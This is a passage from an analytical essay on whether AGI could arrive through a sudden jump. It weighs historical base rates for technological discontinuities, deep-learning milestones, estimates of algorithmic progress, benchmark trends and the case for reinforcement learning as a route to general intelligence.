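4. So finding the algorithm for intelligence could bring a huge jump.

The evidence for the third step includes how quickly evolution produced human intelligence. Byrnes also tries to support it by arguing that the cortex runs a single algorithm. Some people suspect that the kind of thinking needed for Go would be enough for most intellectual work, given a way to handle many different contexts. But deep learning may already be the simple algorithm. In that case, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, which would normally bring steady progress.

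AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Most simple inventions must therefore have arrived without a jump, even if jumps are more common among simple inventions than complicated ones.

The strength of this reply depends on how many inventions are as simple as the supposed algorithm. Suppose 3 in every 100 inventions cause a large jump. If 30 of the 100 are that simple, at most 3 of those 30, or 10%, can have caused one. If only 2 are that simple, both could have, so we can't infer anything from the rarity of jumps. AI Impacts anticipates this objection, arguing that if almost nothing is that simple, we need a strong reason to believe that intelligence is. So a defender of the argument must either accept a low chance of a jump or make an unusual claim about intelligence.

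AI Impacts said it would find the argument compelling if someone gave a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions, and if it turned out that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps and earlier searches had missed this. Nobody has settled the second point, because the study didn't sort its trends by the simplicity of the invention. Grace lists as open the closely related question of whether jumps come more from new insights than from steady work on known methods.

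AI Impacts wrote this reply before finishing the study, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. At the time, it called the general rate "extremely low", which is hard to reconcile with Grace's later conclusion. The reply still works if the rate is somewhat higher, but it is weaker.

### Does AGI belong with ships and bridges?

A general rate is useful only if AGI resembles the technologies used to calculate it. In the discussions that followed Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate, one participant asked how someone in 1800 could have estimated the power of a bomb that used unknown physics. The history of ships and buildings would have been almost no help, because the answer depended on what happens inside atoms. The participant argued that we should likewise reason about AGI from what we know about brains and computation, rather than from a list of inventions that didn't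 take over the world.

Another participant replied that base rates (how often something happens in similar cases) are for people who don't yet have the details. You should doubt a randomly chosen claim that a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home, but change your mind if you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. This participant started at about 5% for an enormous jump in AI, and knew of nothing about AI comparable to new physics. The disagreement therefore depends on whether general intelligence works on a different principle from today's neural networks, as Byrnes believes.

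A third participant defended the historical cases because they are also evidence about inventors. For example, they show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often people overestimate how much a new technology differs from the old one. People still do much of the research on AGI, so that evidence is relevant however strange AGI itself turns out to be.

The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Sempere's technologies suggest 8%, AI Impacts' hand-picked trends suggest 32%, and its six trends that measure something close to a product's purpose suggest 0%. Major discoveries in basic science might be a fairer comparison for a new principle of intelligence. Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries on the scale of high-temperature superconductivity, and she links two of the ten large jumps to discoveries of that kind, which gives a rate of about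 3%. However, many of the 70, such as a better understanding of pulsars, did not give anyone a new ability.

The percentage depends on the group chosen, but a large jump is not the usual outcome in any of them. These percentages also count jumps at any point in the period studied, so the chance of one just as AI reaches human level should be lower, unless something about that level makes a jump more likely.

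AGI could also be a special case as the first member of a new category. The number of AGI systems will go from zero to one, which is an infinite jump by AI Impacts' formula. The first scooter of any brand produces the same jump, so AI Impacts excludes such cases. It argues that if a new ability matters, some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump as well. This is a sensible test for AGI because it doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line for general intelligence.

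### A method nobody has described

Most of the ten large jumps came from known methods. The Great Eastern was much larger than earlier ships, and the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, gave up accuracy and payload for range. Telegraphs worked on land before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic. Several crews were preparing to fly across the ocean for a newspaper's prize when Alcock and Brown succeeded.

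The superconductor comes closest to an unknown recipe, because accepted theory gave no reason to look in its family of materials. Even so, specialists had about a year's notice from the 1986 ceramic. Nuclear weapons also qualify if we judge from a decade earlier, before the discovery of fission. Two cases in ten is a rough count from a tiny sample, but it suggests that jumps from undescribed methods are much rarer than jumps in general.

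The historical rate is a reason to start with a low probability of a century-sized jump from an unknown AGI method, perhaps a few percent, and to raise it only on specific evidence. We can't use the rate to infer whether such a method exists, because the records contain only methods that somebody found. It is also of little use for predicting a jump of two or three years, which would be far below AI Impacts' threshold but could still leave governments and companies unprepared.

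Some jumps were predictable from the right graph. Grace points out that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have foreseen that intercontinental missiles would deliver weapons across the Atlantic much faster than anything before them. The AI equivalent would be a method that improves quickly at something important but lacks one ability it needs to compete. Researchers can watch for this in existing methods, including obscure ones, but they can't plot the progress of a method nobody has thought of.

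## What did earlier changes of method do to measured AI progress?

AI's history is a closer comparison for AGI than ships and explosives. Scores exist from before and after three changes of method since 2012: deep learning for recognising images, the transformer for language, and RL for training language models to reason. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show what such changes have looked like in AI.

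### AlexNet

According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, people doubted that the learning programs of the day would benefit from a collection of labelled photographs as large as ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li spent more than two years building it anyway, and it received little attention for the first couple of years after its release in 2009. From 2010, teams competed every year to write the program that labelled the pictures best. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with many layers.

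The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. By that standard, the winners mislabelled 28.2% of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012, an improvement of 9.4 percentage points over the previous winner. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that improvement would have taken almost four years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

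AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gets the same figure from a straight line through the raw percentages. This may understate the achievement, because halving an error rate of 2% is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%. Using the logarithm of the error rate makes the jump four years, and using its reciprocal makes it six. All three figures are below the ten-year threshold in AI Impacts' general study. They also rest on a trend of only two earlier contests, which almost any curve would fit.

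AlexNet was a lineage change, because earlier winners had relied on hand-designed features. It was also a frontier jump, though much smaller than those in the list of ten large jumps. Every other team in 2012 still mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures, so without AlexNet the best score would hardly have moved. By contrast, GANs and diffusion models improved together on the tiny-photograph test in 2020.

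The winning error rate also began to fall faster. It fell by about 9% between 2010 and 2011, and by an average of about 40% a year between 2012 and 2015, when Microsoft's ResNet brought it down to 3.6%. Much of the speedup came from other teams switching to deep networks and improving them.

AlexNet is therefore better evidence for the diffusion argument than diffusion itself. Most specialists had neglected neural networks, and one contest entry put them ahead. But little of the recipe was new. Both this type of network and the way of training it dated from the 1980s. The Toronto team added a huge collection of pictures, two gaming graphics cards and some improvements to the design. Similar networks had also won smaller contests already, including one for recognising traffic signs in 2011, so people who followed this work already knew about the method.

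### Transformers

Before transformers, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one piece of text at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A transformer can look back directly at every earlier piece in its context, which is the text it has available. During training, it can also process all the pieces of a text at once, which suits modern chips.

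In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a transformer's loss, its error at predicting text, falls as developers add resources. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% across a huge range of model sizes. The LSTMs they trained for comparison did about as well as transformers on words near the start of the context but fell behind on later words, where an LSTM's running summary of the preceding text has to cover more.

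Byrnes uses this comparison in *Foom & Doom 1*. Because the two architectures have different curves, he sees no reason why a new paradigm should follow today's relation between compute and performance. That is a fair inference, but we can't infer from the comparison how much better another curve might be.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers and measured how many times as much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. This multiple grew with model size.

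| Where the comparison is made | Extra compute an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Weaker of two performance levels in the experiments | 7.9 times |
| Stronger of the two levels | 29 times |
| Typical training run of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 times |
| Typical training run of 2023 (extrapolated, against an early type of transformer) | 352 times |

One method's advantage over another can grow even when neither method changes. For example, suppose each 10% cut in error multiplies the compute needed by four with the old method and by three with the new one, and both start with the same error and the same compute. After ten cuts, the old method needs 18 times as much compute as the new one, and after twenty it needs 315 times as much.

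A 77-fold saving in compute would have been hard to see in the scores, even though it sounds like a frontier jump about as large as AlexNet's. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so the saving equals about three years of that growth. But Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, and by that rule 77 times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 20%.

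The gain from transformers didn't arrive all at once. Researchers had introduced attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw on earlier parts of a text, about three years before the transformer and had used it to improve machine translation. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do), looked at a graph of the best language-modelling scores over time and saw essentially no jump when transformers arrived. He saw only a possible change in slope, which might have come from a switch to a different test.

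On this evidence, the transformer started a new line of models and then changed the rate of progress. Its largest effect came later, as companies spent more and its advantage over LSTMs widened.

### Where the steady progress came from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used over 200 published evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly methods improved. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. Their central estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient over the whole period.

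Gundlach and colleagues did not find the constant stream of inventions that such a figure suggests. They took a modern transformer, reversed individual improvements, and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined system was only 7.9 times as efficient.

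Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the scale of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360 times, or nearly 12 doublings. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for about eight and a half of those doublings. Almost two more come from Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that training data should grow as fast as the number of parameters. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models, with relatively little extra data. Following that advice wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones. Everything else in the total adds up to less than one and a half doublings.

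If this analysis is right, much of the apparently steady progress came from one architecture whose advantage grew with computing budgets. A series of ever larger transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but gains nothing after its first improvement when compared with a plain transformer of the same size. A smooth exponential trend can therefore hide one large change of method, and it may not continue if budgets stop growing.

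The 2023 figure depends on a long extrapolation, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the figure a great deal. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers but have hardly worked on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Anson Ho and colleagues' estimate, and better training data may explain some of the difference.

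MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for recent models, with the compute needed to match an existing model falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, counting training after pretraining. A commenter objected that the result depends largely on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A model trained inefficiently is easy to match with less compute a year later. The estimate is useful for predicting how soon rivals will catch up, but less useful for judging how quickly the best methods improve.

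### What Byrnes concludes from this

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes draws on Gundlach and colleagues to support his prediction of a sudden jump. He agrees that the transformer made a huge difference. Apart from that and the correction to scaling, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year.

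Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built to match GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), tuning to the hardware (2.5) and better data (8), which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit, so they don't test it.

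Byrnes is interested in how much room for improvement remains once researchers have found a paradigm. If they quickly get close to its best possible performance, a new paradigm could go from working at all to working extremely well with very little further research. But if refinement takes thousands of person-years and yields a thousandfold gain, the transition would be gradual. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours quick refinement, though he calls his premise "a big 'if'", says he has no experience of training language models, and doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

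AlexNet's successors are evidence for the other side. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. AlexNet was evidently far from the best that deep learning allowed, and a large field needed several years to close the gap. Byrnes says that research on ImageNet might give a different picture, but that he didn't check it.

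The long refinement of training data is also a problem for his view. He anticipates this objection and expects a brain-like system to depend much less on a training collection, so the slow work of improving data wouldn't hold it back. That may be true, but the history of language models can't support it because it is a claim about the new method.

### Methods that look better at larger scale

If a method's advantage grows with compute, researchers may miss it in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could do worse than its rivals in small tests and overtake them in large ones. A company that tried such a method at full scale could be surprised by how well it worked, and outsiders would see a jump in frontier performance.

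Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* emphasises instead that these methods become easier to find as budgets grow. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers would need little skill to notice. On this view, the transformer could not have stayed undiscovered for very long while budgets kept rising.

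Growing budgets make it more likely that anyone who tries an unknown AGI recipe at scale will notice if it is much better than existing methods. They also increase the gain when someone first tries it, because its advantage widens the longer it goes untried. Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide, since larger computers could make methods useful that had no value at smaller scales.

Forethought also suspects that RLVR, in which a program checks a model's answers, works better at larger scale. A model has to succeed sometimes before reward can reinforce anything, and small models seem to level off sooner. Forethought grants that no experiment has shown this conclusively.

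### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used "reasoning" models. Developers use RL to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models were still language models, so they departed less from their predecessors than the transformer had. They differed mainly in their training objective and learning rule.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, puts the growth at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

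These data may show a jump as well as a change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

The size of the effect is easier to judge in years. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024. If the best score had risen by 8 points a year from there, it would have reached about 133 by December. The full o1 scored 142.3 that month, which put it a little over a year ahead of that trend. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, was about 1.7 years ahead. If the trend starts instead from the first GPT-4 of March 2023, the leads shrink to about four months and ten months. The lead grew from either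 starting point, as expected after a change in slope.

Gundlach and colleagues cite another estimate, that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute budgets take about 1.6 years to increase that much. But a reasoning model also uses much more compute to answer each question.

METR instead measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. These rates depend heavily on the start date. For example, METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or about sevenfold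 growth a year.

Epoch dates the start of the acceleration to April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning model. If that date is right, reasoning models can't explain why the acceleration began. But the date may be wrong, because the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's score of 125.8, for instance, has an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. Epoch says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and more RL. In METR's data, Epoch dates the equivalent change to October 2024 and estimates that it was smaller, at 40%.

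The index's units are a deeper problem. **General capability** compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The distances between scores come from a statistical model, so "twice as fast" is partly a product of that model. The essay also points out that people design benchmarks in response to existing AI systems, and relates this to the acceleration of 2024. If researchers favoured tests of mathematics and code just as developers started training on those subjects, the index would show faster progress than people using AI for other work would notice.

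METR has few tasks left that are long enough to measure the best models. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that length. Its data therefore can't show whether the fast pace lasted through 2026.

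Epoch AI's index can still register progress. Epoch reports that the best score has risen in a straight line at about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. The reasoning is that a company can quickly multiply a small RL budget, but once RL is a large part of the total, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The index had not slowed as of September 2026.

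### One test can leap while the index stays on trend

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments and requires it to work out the rules. People solve all of them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.50% for the best AI system when the test came out in March. In July, *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model under the same standard conditions.

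The frontier score on this test jumped enormously in half a year, but Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year, close to its usual rate. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 167.

The two records can both be right, because a test measures well only over a limited range of ability. Suppose a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty:

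score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8 × (ability − difficulty)))

If the difficulty is 100, a model with an ability of 93.4 scores 0.5%, and one with an ability of 100.6 scores 62%. That leap takes 7.2 points of ability, about what Epoch's index gains in half a year. The 0.8, which sets how steeply the score climbs, was invented to match the example, so this shows only that steady progress could produce the leap. An index built from many tests rises more evenly because scores on different tests climb fastest at different times.

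The score also depended on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's context. That 37-point difference came from how people ran a finished model, as did the gain from guidance in image generation.

Nobody outside the companies can say what produced the rest, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish full accounts of how they train their best models. The rise might reflect a new learning rule, more compute, or practice on similar games, and each would have different implications for the prospects of an unknown recipe. The two companies made large gains within about six weeks of each other, which is some evidence against a secret method that only one of them had. The same lack of disclosure limits the evidence on reasoning models. Researchers can date the change in slope, but for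 most leading systems they can't replace one part while keeping the others fixed, as ARC Prize did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

### Are sudden abilities real?

An older dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One of their examples was multi-digit arithmetic, where accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

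Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the sudden jumps. For example, a ten-step task might count as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time then solves the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A modest and perhaps entirely smooth improvement on individual steps therefore raises the score more than fivefold. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps disappeared.

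This explains why a score can jump without a jump in the underlying ability, but the jump can still matter. A proof with one false step fails, even if every other step is right. Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company is similar, because it involves thousands of decisions, some of which can ruin the company.

The same arithmetic helps interpret METR's results. A model that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps. If its error rate halves, so that it gets 97.5% right, it has an even chance of finishing about 27 steps. So a horizon that doubles every few months may mean that errors are halving at that rate, with no new kind of ability. This calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal and independent of the others, but a good reasoning model corrects some of its mistakes. Learning to do that could lengthen the horizon much faster than the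 accuracy of single steps would suggest.

### Two candidates that raised expectations

"Hierarchical Reasoning Model", a 2025 paper, looked like the obscure paper that the diffusion argument predicts. Its model has 27 million parameters and two modules that repeatedly process a puzzle, one faster than the other. Admirers compared it with large language models that have thousands of times as many parameters and were trained on much of the internet, and concluded that it was vastly more efficient.

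Readers of the forum post that forecast a successor at GPT-4's level within six months found several problems with this comparison. The network only solved puzzles, and 27 million parameters is ordinary for a specialist. AlphaZero, which only played board games, may have had about 23 million. The developers had also trained the network on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. The rules allowed this, but it meant the puzzles were not entirely new to the network when it was tested. For each puzzle, it then solved 1,000 altered versions, such as rotated and recoloured ones, and chose the two most common answers. Another method, which learned from a single puzzle with no earlier training, had already reached 20% on the same kind of test.

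ARC Prize swapped in an ordinary transformer of similar size, got about the same result, and attributed much of the benefit to refining an answer repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model, released later in 2025 with only 7 million parameters, kept this repeated refinement, simplified the design and did better on the puzzles. Like its predecessor, it worked on puzzles and not on language.

Traders on a prediction market gave the forecast a 12% chance, and later 9%. The deadline passed in February 2026, and no widely known model had met the forecast. One reader had argued that the developers probably wouldn't have published if they could see a way to reach GPT-4's level within six months. Another thought that many new architectures could compete with transformers if somebody invested in them, but that nobody would invest while transformers kept improving. The failed forecast is evidence against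 the early hopes for this design, but it does little to refute the claim about investment.

Diffusion language models have got further. In a common version, a network learns to fill in words that have been hidden in a text. To write, it starts with every word hidden and fills in several at a time, in any order. An ordinary language model writes one word at a time, so diffusion can be much faster. LLaDA, a 2025 diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size. Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion the same year. By Google's figures, it roughly matched one of the company's small models at writing code but did clearly worse on difficult science questions.

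Diffusion language models have continued to grow. LLaDA2.0, released in late 2025, reached 100 billion parameters by converting ordinary language models instead of training from scratch. But by 2026 none of the companies with the highest-scoring general models had described its flagship as a diffusion model. One participant in the debate over the Hierarchical Reasoning Model called diffusion a "sidegrade", meaning a different way to do the same job but not a better one, and that seems a fair description so far.

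Diffusion took over image generation within about two years of becoming competitive, but it hasn't taken over text, where the established method was stronger, despite its fame and much larger research budgets. If it eventually does, it will probably be because it is cheaper at a similar quality. That would change the method behind the best systems but have little effect on what they can do.

### Does a new lineage imply a leap?

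Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, argued with Kwa about this. Ruthenis began by arguing that evolution and neural network training both proceed by small changes, each of which has to be an improvement, but that people don't search for inventions this way. Nobody got to the aeroplane by gradually adjusting a carriage, he said, or to the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. His example from AI was the move from fully connected networks, the simplest design, to transformers.

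Kwa replied that progress can be smooth without a smooth path between designs, as long as many small improvements add up. He cited a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 21 innovations had made training 15 times faster. Researchers had reached the transformer through several intermediate designs, including LSTMs.

Ruthenis then made a better argument by comparing AGI to the car. Horses were once the best personal transport, but people developed cars by combining ideas from elsewhere, not by breeding horses. He expects AGI to come similarly from research that is out of favour now, and the progress to look continuous only in hindsight.

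Kwa agreed that a technology from a different lineage often displaces the leading one, but denied that performance must jump when it does. Cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses, and early mechanical refrigerators competed with ice shipped from Maine. Of Ruthenis's examples, he accepted only rockets as a real discontinuity. Ruthenis had imagined a single architectural innovation in the 2030s leading to an AI takeover within a year. Kwa estimated that this would require compressing about eight years of progress into one, and that the transformer had changed the slope of language-modelling progress by less than a factor of two.

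Ruthenis didn't want to argue about performance, since his claim had been about designs, but he offered a good explanation for Kwa's pattern. A new approach is usually promising in theory but works badly at first. People improve the prototypes, and the technology starts to sell as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. The best available performance therefore rises smoothly through the change, even when the two technologies have nothing in common.

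Diffusion fits this explanation well, since it spent years behind GANs and overtook them by small margins on most tests. AlexNet fits it less well. Neural networks had been improving on small problems, but nobody had entered a large network in the contest, so there was no public record of the stage at which they were merely competitive. Kwa allows for such cases, giving even odds that another big architectural innovation, if one arrives, will change only the slope. Assuming that AGI arrives around 2033 through a large innovation, he guesses that a moderately different architecture will appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

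Ruthenis's explanation also assumes that a method is released, or at least published, when it first outperforms existing ones. A company that developed a new architecture in private could keep improving it well past that point. Outsiders would then see a sudden jump, although the company's researchers had watched it build up over months.

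## Why do some researchers hold that reinforcement learning is the route to AGI?

Some researchers think an existing line of research, reinforcement learning (RL), will overtake language models. They include Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero. Both expect the most capable AI to learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens, and much less from what people have written.

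### The mathematics of learning from reward

At each time step t, an RL agent is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward is 0 until the game ends. The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

J = E[Σ_t γ^t · r_t]

The sum adds up the rewards from one attempt, and E averages that total over all the ways the attempt could turn out. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73.

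The policy gradient is one way to increase J. If R is the discounted total from one attempt, then

∇J = E[R · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the policy's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The agent tries something, and training then makes every action in that attempt more likely, in proportion to R. In a winning game, a blunder is reinforced as much as a brilliant move. But blunders occur more often in lost games, so over many games good moves become more likely relative to blunders.

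Suppose a machine has two buttons, and only the left one gives a reward of 1. A single parameter θ sets the probability of pressing left to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. If the agent presses left, the formula gives a change of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.5 and the probability of pressing left rises to 62%. A second left press adds 0.38 to θ and raises the probability to 71%. If the agent presses right, it receives nothing and θ stays the same, so the agent can learn only after it happens to press left.

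### From reward to intelligence

In 2004 Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues make a different claim. They argue that an agent pursuing even one simple reward would develop perception, language, social skills and the other abilities we associate with intelligence if its environment were complex enough to require them.

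Silver and colleagues' most extreme example is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand tides. Eventually it might need to invent machinery, found a company to collect pebbles or persuade people to help. They conclude that the choice of reward may hardly matter for producing general intelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition and doesn't mention human work.

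They also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would become generally intelligent in practice. If so, they say, RL offers a complete pathway to AGI.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and criticizes its supporters for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. Part of the thesis is true almost by definition. If collecting the most pebbles requires language, the best possible pebble collector has language. But a real learner may never get near the best possible policy, and might only ever pick up the pebbles within reach. Evolution has selected for reproduction for billions of years in the richest environment we know, and most of the resulting organisms are bacteria. The conjecture about method therefore matters more than the hypothesis, and supporting it requires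 evidence that learners get past the easy strategies.

### AlphaZero and dopamine

AlphaZero is the best evidence from AI. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program uses both to search hundreds of possible continuations, which usually produces a better choice than the network's first guess. It plays games against itself this way. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimate closer to the game's result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The next search starts from better guesses, so the network and the search improve together.

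AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

Silver and colleagues emphasise how many skills AlphaZero learned from such a simple reward. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, shapes, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero's only objective was to win, yet it found new openings, learned to balance attack and defence, and played safe when ahead. The same algorithm then learned a different set of skills in chess and in shogi, a Japanese board game.

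AlphaZero is good evidence that a learner can get far beyond the easy strategies. But only the algorithm was general. Each game needed its own training run, and the program trained on chess couldn't play Go. AlphaZero was also given the exact rules of each game, so its search could compute the result of any move without error.

The other evidence comes from animals. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, doesn't wait for the end of an attempt. It keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow each state s, and after every step it calculates a prediction error:

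δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The algorithm raises V(s) slightly if δ is positive, which means things have gone better than expected, and lowers it if δ is negative.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a monkey receives juice shortly afterwards. The juice is worth 1, and γ is 1. At first every estimate is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many repetitions, the estimate for the light has risen to 1, and the juice, now fully expected, produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The monkey still can't predict the light, so the error of 1 now occurs when the light comes on. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

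The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found this pattern in monkeys' dopamine cells. The cells fired when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted juice, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice didn't come. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings as a temporal-difference error. As Transformer points out, Sutton and Barto had worked out the algorithm years before anyone noticed the match.

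Dopamine cells in animal brains behave according to a formula that engineers first wrote for machines, which strongly supports the view that animals learn from reward. This is weaker evidence about where human intelligence comes from. Rats have dopamine cells that behave the same way but can't do things like write mathematical proofs, so something else in the human brain must account for the difference. Even the best-known animal evidence is therefore consistent with RL being one necessary ingredient among several.

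### The ceiling on human data

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that language models need another way to learn. They grant that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But like Demski, they think human data limits how capable models can become, and they add that developers have used up most of the high-quality text, or soon will.

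Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on human thought inherits people's mistakes. One trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think AI must do the same.

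Human ratings also limit how capable a system can become, so Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which are based on what happened in the world. For example, somebody could bake a cake from a recipe and report how it tasted, instead of judging the recipe on paper. Their other examples include exam results for a language tutor and measured strength for a system that designs materials. They also want agents to learn continuously over months or years, and to plan with a world model that the agents keep correcting.

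Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language so that a program can check them. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs, then generated around 100 million more through RL, and in 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This thousandfold increase supports their claim that data from experience can outgrow human data. But AlphaProof needed the human proofs to start, so it is poor evidence that a system could do without them.

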